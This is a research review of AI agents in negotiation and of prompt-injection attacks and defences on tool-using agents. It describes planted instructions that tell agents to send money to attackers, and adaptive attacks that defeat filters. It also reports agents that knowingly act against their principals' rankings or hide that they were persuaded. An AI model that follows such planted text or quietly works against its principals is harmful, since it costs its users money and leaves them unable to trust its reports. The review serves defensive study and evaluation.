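The buyer was Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and an untrained copy of the same model played the seller. In each of 60 rounds, the buyer bargained over 64 Amazon products, eight times per product, for a total of about 31,000 negotiations.

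One of the test products was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had $56 to spend. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered all $56 and told the seller that this was its maximum, which scored 0. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and got the cologne at that price, which scored 0.79.

The buyer learned to open lower in the first 12 rounds, and in rounds 12 to 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then offered a little more, and the deal rate recovered. After round 30, it lowered its opening offers again but kept closing about 90% of the deals that could benefit both sides.

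The researchers tested the trained buyer on 128 new products against a neutral seller, three hostile sellers and a stronger neutral seller played by GPT-5.4. Each cell shows the agreement rate, then the average score.

| Seller | Qwen3-30B before training | Qwen3-30B after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73%, 0.01 | 92%, 0.77 | 92%, 0.40 |
| Begging | 59%, −0.02 | 77%, 0.70 | 89%, 0.38 |
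| Insulting | 35%, −0.16 | 73%, 0.50 | 64%, 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 1%, −0.37 | 40%, 0.12 | 7%, 0.03 |
| Neutral, played by GPT-5.4 | 61%, −0.27 | 75%, 0.41 | 91%, 0.18 |

This experiment tested the same model as a buyer before and after training, each time against both neutral and hostile sellers. Training raised the buyer's score and its agreement rate with every seller. It also reduced the share of negotiations in which the buyer offered more than its budget, from 10% to 0.1% with the neutral seller and from 37% to about 1% with the unyielding seller.

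The gap between the agent's scores with the neutral and the insulting seller widened from 0.17 before training to 0.27 afterwards, but only because its score with the neutral seller had risen.

The trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4. With the begging seller, it closed 77% of deals, against 89% for GPT-5.4, and a seller who begs may be honest and really need the money. With the stronger seller, it closed 75%, against 91% for GPT-5.4. In both cases the better prices more than made up for the missed deals, but a principal who urgently needs the goods might prefer the buyer that closes more often.

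The scores against the hostile sellers don't fit the paper's definitions. A failed negotiation scores 0, so the average score can't exceed the agreement rate times the average share of the surplus in completed deals. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer has an agreement rate of 77% and a reported share of 70%, so its average score should be at most 0.54, but the paper reports 0.70. Either the shares count failed negotiations as zero or the scores exclude them.

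On the less favourable reading, the trained buyer's true averages against the begging, insulting and unyielding sellers are 0.54, 0.37 and 0.05. GPT-5.4's are 0.34, 0.14 and almost zero, so the trained buyer still does better. On the other reading, GPT-5.4's share against the unyielding seller is tiny mostly because 93% of the talks failed, and the few deals it made may have been quite good. The table above uses the appendix's figures, but the main text gives GPT-5.4 lower scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers.

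A more serious limitation is that none of these sellers had instructions to lie about the rules or forge a notice. They pleaded, threatened and refused. The training seems to have taught the buyer to ignore pressure, but nobody has tested it against a profit-driven attacker to see whether it would also ignore a message from a fake marketplace official.

### When walking away scores the same as losing money

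Bergemann and colleagues also trained negotiators, with much less success. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, bargain with itself, and trained two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate a selection of those negotiations. They then trained both models further with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1.

Imitation training made most of the agents choosier about deals, and Qwen3-14B earned less as a result when selling to GPT-4.1. Before training, it closed 97% of the possible deals and kept 39% of the surplus in each, so it earned about 38% of the available surplus. After training, it closed only 49% of the possible deals. Its share per deal rose, but to no more than 68% even in its best price range, so it earned at most about 34% of the available surplus.

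The weakest agent, Qwen3-8B, had no such trade-off. Before training, it closed 54% of its possible purchases from GPT-4.1 and kept 22% of the surplus. Imitation training raised those figures to 70% and 41%. An agent that starts out bargaining badly enough can therefore get both better prices and more deals from this training. The effects carried over to OpenAI's o3-mini, a seller that neither model had trained against. On the cheapest items, Qwen3-8B's share of the surplus rose from 2% to 32%.

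Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. Qwen3-14B's agreement rate as a seller went back up to 99%, and its share of the surplus fell back to 40%. Qwen3-8B also became easier to exploit. When it was selling to o3-mini and no profitable deal was available, it sold at a loss 4% of the time at the start, 0.25% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

The likely cause is the scoring. Bergemann and colleagues gave the agent points for well-formed commands and consistent offers, plus its share of the surplus if it closed a deal. A deal at a loss earned no surplus points, the same as walking away, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away. Since a deal might also turn out to be profitable, the agent learned to close deals.

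The Amazon buyer's score included a penalty for overpaying, and the buyer almost stopped making over-budget offers. The two experiments also differ in model size, opponents and many other ways, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty to their own scoring, which would test its effect directly.

### One seller and several buyers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, used profit-based training on a seller that has to choose whom to bargain with. Three buyers with different secret budgets want the same product. The seller can send only seven messages in total, and at most three to any one buyer, so it can't haggle with all of them to the end. The buyers are copies of the trained Amazon buyer, so they bargain hard. Their opening offers are always 25–30% of the list price, so they reveal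 nothing about their budgets.

The score is the seller's profit as a share of the gap between its cost and the list price, capped at 1. No deal scores 0, and offering to sell below cost scores −1. At the start of training, the seller offered to sell below cost in about a quarter of negotiations, but within 12 steps it had almost stopped. Next it learned to close more deals, at prices barely above cost. It learned to hold out for high prices and find the buyer who could pay them only after step 30.

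Liu and colleagues then switched to an unfamiliar market with five buyers, nine messages, a wider mix of budgets, and opening offers that the buyers choose themselves.

| Seller | Market | Agreement rate | Share of the gap per deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Familiar | 36% | 5% | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | Familiar | 83% | 70% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | Familiar | 68% | 18% | 0.12 |
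| Qwen3-30B, untrained | Unfamiliar | 74% | 19% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | Unfamiliar | 71% | 77% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 | Unfamiliar | 95% | 42% | 0.40 |

In the familiar market, training improved every measure. In the unfamiliar one, the trained seller closed slightly fewer deals than before training and 24 percentage points fewer than GPT-5.1, but it still earned the most. If it had matched GPT-5.1's deal rate by closing the extra deals on GPT-5.1's terms, its average score would have risen by about 0.10, to 0.64. That difference is a rough estimate of how much its firmness lowered its score. The trained seller never sold below cost in either market.

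### Is agreeableness the weakness?

Liu and colleagues blame the poor results of general-purpose models on agreeableness. Developers train chat models on ratings from people, who like polite and cooperative answers, so the models concede when they should hold firm. If this is right, robustness and profit needn't conflict. An agent that stopped trying to please its counterparties would be harder to exploit and would also get better prices from those who weren't trying to exploit it.

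The trained buyer's results fit this account, since it improved against both neutral and hostile sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results as a buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament fit it too. It gave up 67% of its remaining surplus per round, more than any other buyer. Despite these concessions, it had the lowest agreement rate (86%), as well as the smallest share of the surplus (24%).

But the same model did well as a seller, closing 95% of its possible deals and keeping 58% of the surplus. A general tendency to please should have hurt its results in both roles.

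Other failures look more like incompetence. In the cologne sale, the untrained buyer's private reasoning described a price of $60 as "still within my budget ($56)", an error that more assertiveness would not fix. In the three-buyer market, GPT-5.1's main problem was choosing the wrong buyer, not excessive politeness. It contacted nearly all of the buyers but sold to the richest one in only 38% of its deals, hardly better than picking at random. The trained seller found the richest buyer 99.5% of the time.

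Profit-based training probably corrects several weaknesses at once, and these experiments don't separate them. A better test would compare two versions of one model, one trained on human ratings and one not, by having both bargain with the same counterparties before either is trained to negotiate. If agreeableness is the main problem, the version not trained on human ratings should already give away less.

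Even then, agreeableness would explain only some of the ways people exploit agents. It would explain why an agent gives in to a begging seller, but not why an agent bids 3 because a forged notice says higher bids are invalid. The second agent has a false belief about the rules, and a ruthless agent could easily hold the same belief. Removing the urge to please might improve both robustness to pressure and profit, while leaving the agent just as vulnerable to lies about the rules.

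### What toughness costs

The negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, because friendly agents did well in it. It produced 180,098 negotiations, including preliminary rounds. The researchers had GPT-4.5 separately rate each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding) and dominance (assertiveness and firmness), then looked at how the ratings related to the results.

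Warm agents closed more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they earned fewer points per completed deal, but more when failed negotiations were included. Dominant agents claimed more value in price negotiations, even when failures were included. The paper warns that dominance raises the risk of an impasse, but it reports no significant effects of dominance other than on value claimed. Dominant agents tended to have longer conversations, which were associated with impasses.

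Warmth may not produce deals, and long conversations may not prevent them. People wrote these instructions themselves, and someone who thinks to write "show that you understand the other side's needs" may also write clearer instructions in general. Conversation length is even harder to interpret because negotiations stop when the parties agree and tend to continue when they don't. Impasses would therefore be associated with long conversations even if length did no harm.

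The warm agents may also have earned less per deal partly because they closed difficult, low-value deals that the tough agents did not. Suppose an easy deal is worth 10 points and a difficult one is worth 2. A warm agent that closes both averages 6 points per deal. A tough agent that closes only the easy one averages 10, though it earned 2 points less in total and got no better terms on the deal they both made.

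An experimenter could test the cause by adding or removing a few friendly sentences in each set of instructions and running both versions against the same opponents. Doing the same with firmness would show how it affects earnings. Warmth and firmness are also compatible, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between them. For example, an agent can thank the seller, ask about the product and still refuse to pay more than $5.

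A seller can be tough by opening with a high price or by conceding slowly. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 opened as a seller at three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. It kept 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of its possible deals, the best result on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the most slowly. It kept 73% of the surplus but closed only 92% of its possible deals, the lowest rate among the sellers.

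These comparisons are between different models, so something other than bargaining style could explain the gap. The Amazon buyer's training is somewhat better evidence because it follows one model over time. That buyer lost many deals by opening with very low offers in rounds 12 to 20, but not after round 30, when it had become better at keeping the seller talking. Demanding opening offers seem to lose deals mainly when the agent doesn't know how to follow them up.

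All of these results also depend on the other side not changing. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained both the buyer and the seller on their own bargaining profits. The resulting bargaining was aggressive and favoured the seller, and together the two sides earned less than the untrained agents had. A firm that trains its agent against today's accommodating models may therefore overestimate what it will earn once its suppliers have trained theirs.

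## Do stronger models both earn more and resist manipulation better?

A firm that doesn't want to train its own negotiator can switch its agent to a stronger model. Stronger models generally earn more from ordinary counterparties and make far fewer loss-making deals. It is less certain that they resist manipulation better, because nearly all the experiments that compare many models measure performance against opponents who want a good price but aren't instructed to cheat.

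### Why the trade-off might fade, and why it might not

Some of the skills that get an agent a better price from an honest seller should also protect it from dishonest ones. To bargain well, an agent has to work out its own gain from an offer, estimate what the deal is worth to the other side, and give little weight to claims the other side could make just as easily if they were false. In the suspicion-score model, better judgement cut the success rate of attacks from 30% to 7% without any extra refusals. If each new AI model brings a similar gain, the trade-off will gradually stop mattering.

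But attackers can use the new models too. How well an agent spots a liar depends on both its own judgement and how well the liar imitates an honest seller. If liars improve as much as the agent does, the agent will again fall for 30% of attacks, and its owner will again have to choose between being cheated and turning honest people away.

Each view may be right about different skills. Subtracting a cost from a price gets easier as models improve, and a cleverer opponent doesn't make it harder. But judging whether an opponent is telling the truth about another buyer coming at noon also depends on how well the opponent lies, so progress on one side can cancel progress on the other. If so, stronger models should stop making simple mistakes but still fall for convincing lies.

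### Strong sellers and weak buyers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues had nine models trade electronics, vehicles and real estate. The seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and the buyer knew its budget. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations.

OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded the least as a seller. GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, did badly in both roles. As sellers, most of the other models made about 9.6 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the larger versions got better prices in both roles.

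A stronger model helped sellers more than buyers. The average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling, but by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about the experiment, puts the penalty for using a weaker buyer agent at around 2% of the price. Zhu and colleagues compared discounts on 39 cases that all the pairings had completed, so the comparison leaves out any sales that an agent failed to close.

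Weak models failed in opposite ways. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per completed sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models in the main tournament closed many at thin margins. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen had above-average deal rates at every budget level, including the lowest, where the buyer's budget was 80% of the seller's cost and any deal broke one side's limit. o3's deal rate was below average at every level, which was probably sensible at the lowest budget but may have lost it good sales at the higher ones.

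Agents also lost money when nobody cheated them. In Stanford HAI's example, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. Some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Other negotiations deadlocked, and the software counted any that reached 30 rounds as rejections, so these deadlocks look the same in the results as wise refusals.

Buyers with large budgets tended to settle early, although they were told to get the lowest possible price, and buyers with small budgets got bigger discounts on the same products. A principal could exploit this by understating the budget. The agent would probably bargain harder, but it would also turn down every honest seller whose cost lay between the stated limit and the real one. Understating the budget is therefore another form of caution, and it loses more deals when more sellers are in that range.

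### Contracts that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models in supply chain negotiations. A buyer who knows how strong demand will be negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a seller who doesn't. Liang and Xu compared the agents' play with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly after every offer. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three capability tiers, played 9,840 negotiations.

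The weakest tier accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the flagship models. The flagships also created 98.9% of the greatest possible joint surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest tier. This strongly supports the idea that models make fewer plain mistakes as they improve. Liang and Xu deliberately gave the agents no approval steps or cost checks, so the improvement came from the models themselves. A profit check in the software would protect a weak model from money-losing contracts just as well.

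The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The flagships took longer than the weakest models. Liang and Xu estimate that delay destroyed 21–34% of the best possible surplus, though they treat this estimate as a stress test rather than a measure of what time is worth to a firm. If an extra round takes a few seconds, the true loss is close to zero.

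Stronger models didn't always keep more of the surplus they created. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer kept an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's flagship was the easiest seller to bargain down, even though its tier had no recorded loss-making contracts. It kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's kept 48%.

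The stronger of two models from the same company did better as a buyer. GPT-5.2 kept 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%, both against the same GPT-5.2 seller. That difference is much smaller than the differences between models from different companies.

### The best bargainers still follow the first offer

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, doubted that better general reasoning makes models bargain rationally. They tested six models in three bargaining games. In one, a seller valued an item at 40 and a buyer valued it at 60, and each model played 120 games in each role.

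Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but did poorly as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks. General benchmark scores therefore do not reliably predict how a model will bargain.

Ríos and colleagues also had models play 100 games against copies of themselves. Final prices followed opening prices more closely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful bargainer of the six models, than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with correlations of about 0.91 and 0.78. Sellers also tended to open at a few round numbers, such as 50, for items that had cost them quite different amounts.

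Ríos and colleagues interpret the correlation as anchoring, the human habit of staying close to the first number one hears. But an agent that opens high may also concede slowly, which would make both the opening and final prices high even if the first number has no influence on the other side. Replacing the seller's opening offer with a random number would show which explanation is right. If anchoring is the cause, an opponent can take more from the agent by naming an extreme price first, without lying. Eliminating anchoring would then improve the agent's results against both honest and hostile counterparties, so there would be no trade-off.

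*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports on a Yale comparison of five leading models, which it doesn't name. The numbers match the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, so this is almost certainly the same work. Strong models captured a similar share of the surplus on cheap and expensive items, while weaker models did better only on the expensive ones, where the zone of possible agreement was wider. An agent that aims for the middle of the zone and misjudges the price by $3 still makes a good profit if the zone is $40 wide, but takes a loss or loses the sale if it is $4 wide. A test that uses only expensive goods will therefore make a weak model look better than it is.

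*PieArena* (2026) rates frontier agents at the level of MBA students in negotiation, based on 167 human negotiations at a business school and more than 25,000 between AI agents.

### A broken bike and a stack of books

Unlike most comparisons of models, which use invented goods and principals, Project Deal used real ones. Anthropic recruited 69 employees, had Claude ask each of them what they wanted to buy and sell, gave every agent $100 to spend, and let the agents trade on Slack without human help. In the run that led to actual exchanges, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, with equal probability.

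The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and cost $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each, so the better prices didn't come from refusing more offers. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

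People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time if they chose at random. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides. If people can't tell that their agent got a poor price from a friendly colleague's agent, a firm may not learn from complaints that a stranger has manipulated its agent.

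Reading agents' messages may not reveal manipulation either. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 4,400 simulations at Salesforce in which agents shared a social feed with one or two persuaders. A single persuader could shift opinion across a whole network, and the agents it convinced began repeating its argument to others. Agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of messages.

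Project Deal's participants could also tell their agents how to bargain, but this made little difference. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for the asking price, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on what sellers got, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. With a group of this size, Anthropic could have missed a modest effect.

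Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel that used books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score the trades. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the results more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that agents with ruthless instructions did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get a book.

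The agents' limited knowledge of people's preferences held this market back most, and bargaining skill can't fix that. After the short chat, the agents correctly guessed which of two books a person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Instructions can matter far more than they did in these two markets. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, every agent used the same small model, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In Liang and Xu's supply chain, the prompt specified how heavily each agent should discount later deals, and this setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus. "Negotiate hard" is a vaguer instruction, and a good model may already do most of it without being told.

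### Outbargained or cheated?

Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that stronger agents can "exploit" weaker ones. The word covers both hard bargaining and deception, which call for different remedies. In the $4–$8 sale, a buyer that pays $7 because it gave in too soon needs to bargain better. If it paid that much because the seller invented a rival buyer, it needs to check claims, and practice at haggling might not help.

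Zhu and colleagues, Liang and Xu, and Anthropic mainly measured how agents do against better bargainers. The agents may have bluffed or lied without being told to, but nobody measured how much the lies added to their profit. An experimenter could find out by running the same strong seller twice, once free to say anything and once with a filter that blocks false statements. The difference in the buyer's surplus would show how much the buyer lost because of the lies.

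GPT-5.2 shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ in one model. It took part in Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, where models of its class accepted loss-making contracts in at most 0.6% of negotiations. But Wang and colleagues' profit-trained attacker made it lose money in about 13 of 20 games. The size of the gap means little, because the games were different and the attacker had practised on GPT-5.2. Still, a firm that had seen only the supply-chain results would have badly underestimated the risk from a trained attacker.

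In the few comparisons that include manipulators, stronger models mostly do better. GPT-5 lost money to the whimsical strategies far less often than Qwen3-4B, and the models that resisted false credentials in Magentic Marketplace mostly shopped well too. One exception is Claude Fable 5.2, which came only 12th in Vending-Bench 2, where some suppliers cheat.

Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make Project Deal's market especially adversarial. According to 凤凰网's summary, the company is now considering how wary an agent should be of the agent it negotiates with. A person familiar with the work said Anthropic wants agents to be sceptical but not overly suspicious. The company apparently doesn't expect better models to strike that balance without help.

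### New abilities give attackers new openings

A stronger model can also be easier to manipulate because it can do more. Venkit and colleagues tested six models that can read images, using 450 scenarios. In the sales scenarios, a seller's agent tried to change a buyer's agent's first choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla. Pitches with product photos or screenshots of posts were about 17% more effective than text alone. That isn't necessarily harmful, because a photo can be a good reason to change a buyer's mind.

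The results with misinformation are more worrying. The models became more cautious when the researchers described a misleading image in words, but when shown the image itself, even the larger and more capable models became easier to sway. Venkit and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to visual manipulation. Six models are too few to establish that capability is the cause, but it plausibly could be, because a model has to understand an infographic to be misled by its argument, and stronger models are more likely to understand it. Developers have also done most of their safety testing on text, so the models may be less prepared for misleading images.

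Another of the Salesforce experiments weakens the argument that understanding the other side improves both bargaining and resistance. Agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. Some received information about the other side's top priorities and identified what it cared about with over 70% accuracy, but sellers with this information did worse than sellers without it, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%. The informed sellers conceded the buyer's preferred model, colour and interior while moving the final price by less than $1,000.

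### Three models and their hardened versions

Even if stronger models earn more and resist more attacks, hardening any one of them could still reduce its earnings, which would be another case of Simpson's paradox. These invented figures show three generations of a buyer agent before and after hardening:

| Model | Attacks resisted, before → after | Profit per honest seller, before → after |
|---|---|---|
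| Old | 50% → 70% | $1.00 → $0.80 |
| Middle | 70% → 85% | $1.50 → $1.35 |
| New | 90% → 95% | $2.00 → $1.95 |

Across models before hardening, profit is 2.5 cents higher for each extra percentage point of resistance. Hardening any one model lowers its profit by 1 cent for each point gained. Hardening the middle model to 85% reduces its profit to $1.35, whereas the trend across models before hardening would predict a rise to about $1.88. General ability improves both resistance and profit, while hardening in this example only makes the agent refuse more often.

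Hardening the new model costs 5 cents in total, compared with 20 cents for the old one, only because the new model had fewer weaknesses left to fix. The cost per point is still 1 cent, so the trade-off remains. If attackers also upgrade and the new model resists only 70% of their attempts, getting back to 90% will cost 20 cents, the same as hardening the old model did. The firm should still buy the new model, since it earns $1.80 from honest sellers even then.

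Comparisons between model generations therefore depend on the choice of attacker. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to attack every target, which is fair to targets from the same period. If researchers kept using it for years, each new target would face a relatively weaker attacker and would look more robust than it would be against a cheat with an up-to-date model. To see whether the trade-off is fading, they would have to upgrade the attacker along with the target and measure each time how much hardening reduces task performance.

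## Does robustness cost performance in agents that browse, code and use tools?

Researchers who study tool-using agents measure how hardening affects ordinary work much more often than researchers who study markets do. Most tool-use tasks have a right answer, which makes it easier to fill all four cells of the two-by-two design. An agent paying a bill either sends the right amount to the right account or doesn't, whereas a negotiated price is good or bad by degrees and depends on how the counterparty replies.

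This evidence therefore covers both benign performance and performance under attack. But nearly all the attacks are prompt injections, and nobody haggles.

### One agent, three scores

The usual method comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets one of 97 tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file. For the attacked runs, the researchers plant text where the agent will read it, such as in the bill. In their standard attack, this text is written as an important message from the user, with an instruction to do something else first, such as sending the attacker as much money as possible.

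Pairing every task with every attacker's aim in the same workplace gives 629 attacked cases. Running the full set with OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $35. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a small program checks the simulated accounts and inboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The checks produce separate scores for benign performance, performance under attack and attack success. These are the results for four of the ten models they tested:

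| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

The attack lowered GPT-4o's task completion by 19 percentage points, but the attacker achieved its goal in almost half the cases. This drop understates the danger partly because hijacking a task the agent would have failed anyway doesn't lower its completion rate.

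Cohere's Command R+ looks almost perfectly robust, but it completed only a quarter of its tasks even without any attack. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weak models often fail at the attacker's task too, even when they try to follow the injected instructions. They found that more capable models were generally easier to attack. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed about as many ordinary tasks as GPT-4o but followed the attacker's instructions a quarter as often.

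The benign scores are less precise than the paper's margins of error suggest. It reports 69.0% for GPT-4o with a margin of ±3.6 points, which would be right for 629 independent runs. But there are only 97 different tasks, and the margin for 97 independent runs would be about ±9 points.

### Reminders and filters

The simplest defences change only the prompt. When Debenedetti and colleagues repeated the user's request after every tool result, GPT-4o's performance rose from 69% to 86% without an attack and from 50% to 67% under attack, while attack success fell from 48% to 28%. The reminder probably helped the agent keep to its task with or without an attack. A newer model that rarely loses track of its task would presumably gain less. An attacker can also adapt by telling the agent to ignore any later instructions.

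A filter is a second, usually smaller model that screens whatever the agent is about to read. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one from the company ProtectAI that stopped the agent as soon as it flagged something. Attack success dropped to about 8%, but the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack, less than half of what it had completed with no defence, because the filter too often flagged harmless text.

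Filters still reduced performance two years later, when *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models. ProtectAI's filter and another called PIGuard cut benign performance by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless material that the agent needed.

In return, PIGuard blocked AgentDojo's standard attack every time with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Ma and colleagues then had a language model revise the planted text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback, and attack success rose from zero to 28%. *The Attacker Moves Second* had already shown in 2025 that adaptive attacks can break many defences that looked strong against fixed ones.

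The next table compares two filters with two defences that restrict what the agent can do. The attack figures are for GPT-4o-mini against the adaptive attacker.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success | Loss of benign performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.4% | |
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
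| Progent | Allows only tool calls that fit the user's request | 7.7% | At most 7 points |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls and has a model look for instructions that conflict with the request | 6.4% | 18 points |

Progent protected the agent better than either filter and disrupted its ordinary work less. A large loss of performance therefore does not show that a defence is strong. DRIFT reduced attack success by 1.3 points more than Progent, but it also lowered benign performance by at least 11 points more. That trade-off would be worthwhile only if attacks were common and each one did far more damage than a failed task.

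DRIFT looks even worse with Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases both with no defence and with DRIFT, but DRIFT reduced the model's benign performance from 70.2% to 45.6%. Any benefit would have to come from stopping attackers who adapt, and they still succeeded 1.5% of the time.

Those two percentages are exactly 40 and 26 of the 57 tasks in AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel workplaces. A drop of 14 tasks is probably real. Progent's loss of up to 7 points is only about four tasks, which could easily be chance. The true loss might be close to zero or twice the measured one.

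### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Hardening can also change the model itself. SecAlign, one of several training methods, teaches a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the material it reads. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares such methods on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. These are the AgentDojo results for the original model and one of the hardened versions:

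| GPT-OSS-20B | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Hardened | 67.0% | 63.9% |

This experiment tested the agent with and without hardening, both under attack and not, while Wang and colleagues' bargaining experiment did not cover all four combinations. Hardening raised performance without an attack by 13 points. An attack lowered the agent's performance by 17.5 points before hardening and by 3 points after it.

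The 13-point improvement without an attack may have little to do with robustness, because any extra training could make a small model follow its user's request more closely. Training another copy for the same amount of time without planted instructions would show how much of the improvement came from the extra training alone.

Another hardened version shows why one benchmark isn't enough. Its benign performance rose by 5 points on AgentDojo but fell from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, software and daily life. *StepGuard* (2026), which also uses AgentDyn, explains that AgentDyn's tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. For example, a project's web page might tell the agent how to submit a correction. An agent that has learned to ignore every outside instruction will fail such a task. The fall may have other causes, but wrongful refusals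 would be expected to produce one, and AgentDojo offers few chances to detect them.

*Heads of Security* also traces the kind of caution curve that market studies lack. For each method, its researchers trained models at several learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model, to get several combinations of security and performance. Their own method adds learned gates to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next. On AgentDojo and on WASP, another injection benchmark, it gave more security than SecAlign for the same performance. On AgentDyn and a fourth benchmark, the two methods' curves were about equal.

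### Plans that an attacker can't rewrite

A developer can design an agent's software so that obeying planted instructions achieves nothing, instead of teaching the model to recognise them. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any outside text. An agent asked to summarise emails picks only the tool for reading them, so a planted instruction to send one has no effect. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%.

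The method fails when the task and the attack need the same tools, as in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. An agent that pays bills must be able to send money, and the same tool can send money to an attacker.

CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and another group of colleagues, goes further by separating the plan from the data. To pay a bill, it works roughly as follows:

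1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the file, finds the amount and the payee, and makes the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the file and returns only the amount and the payee.
3. The surrounding software records where each value came from and checks it against a security policy before any money moves.

An instruction in the bill to forward the user's emails can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never reads the bill. An attacker can still change the payee's account number in the file, so when that number comes from an untrusted source, the policy has to stop the payment or ask the user to confirm it.

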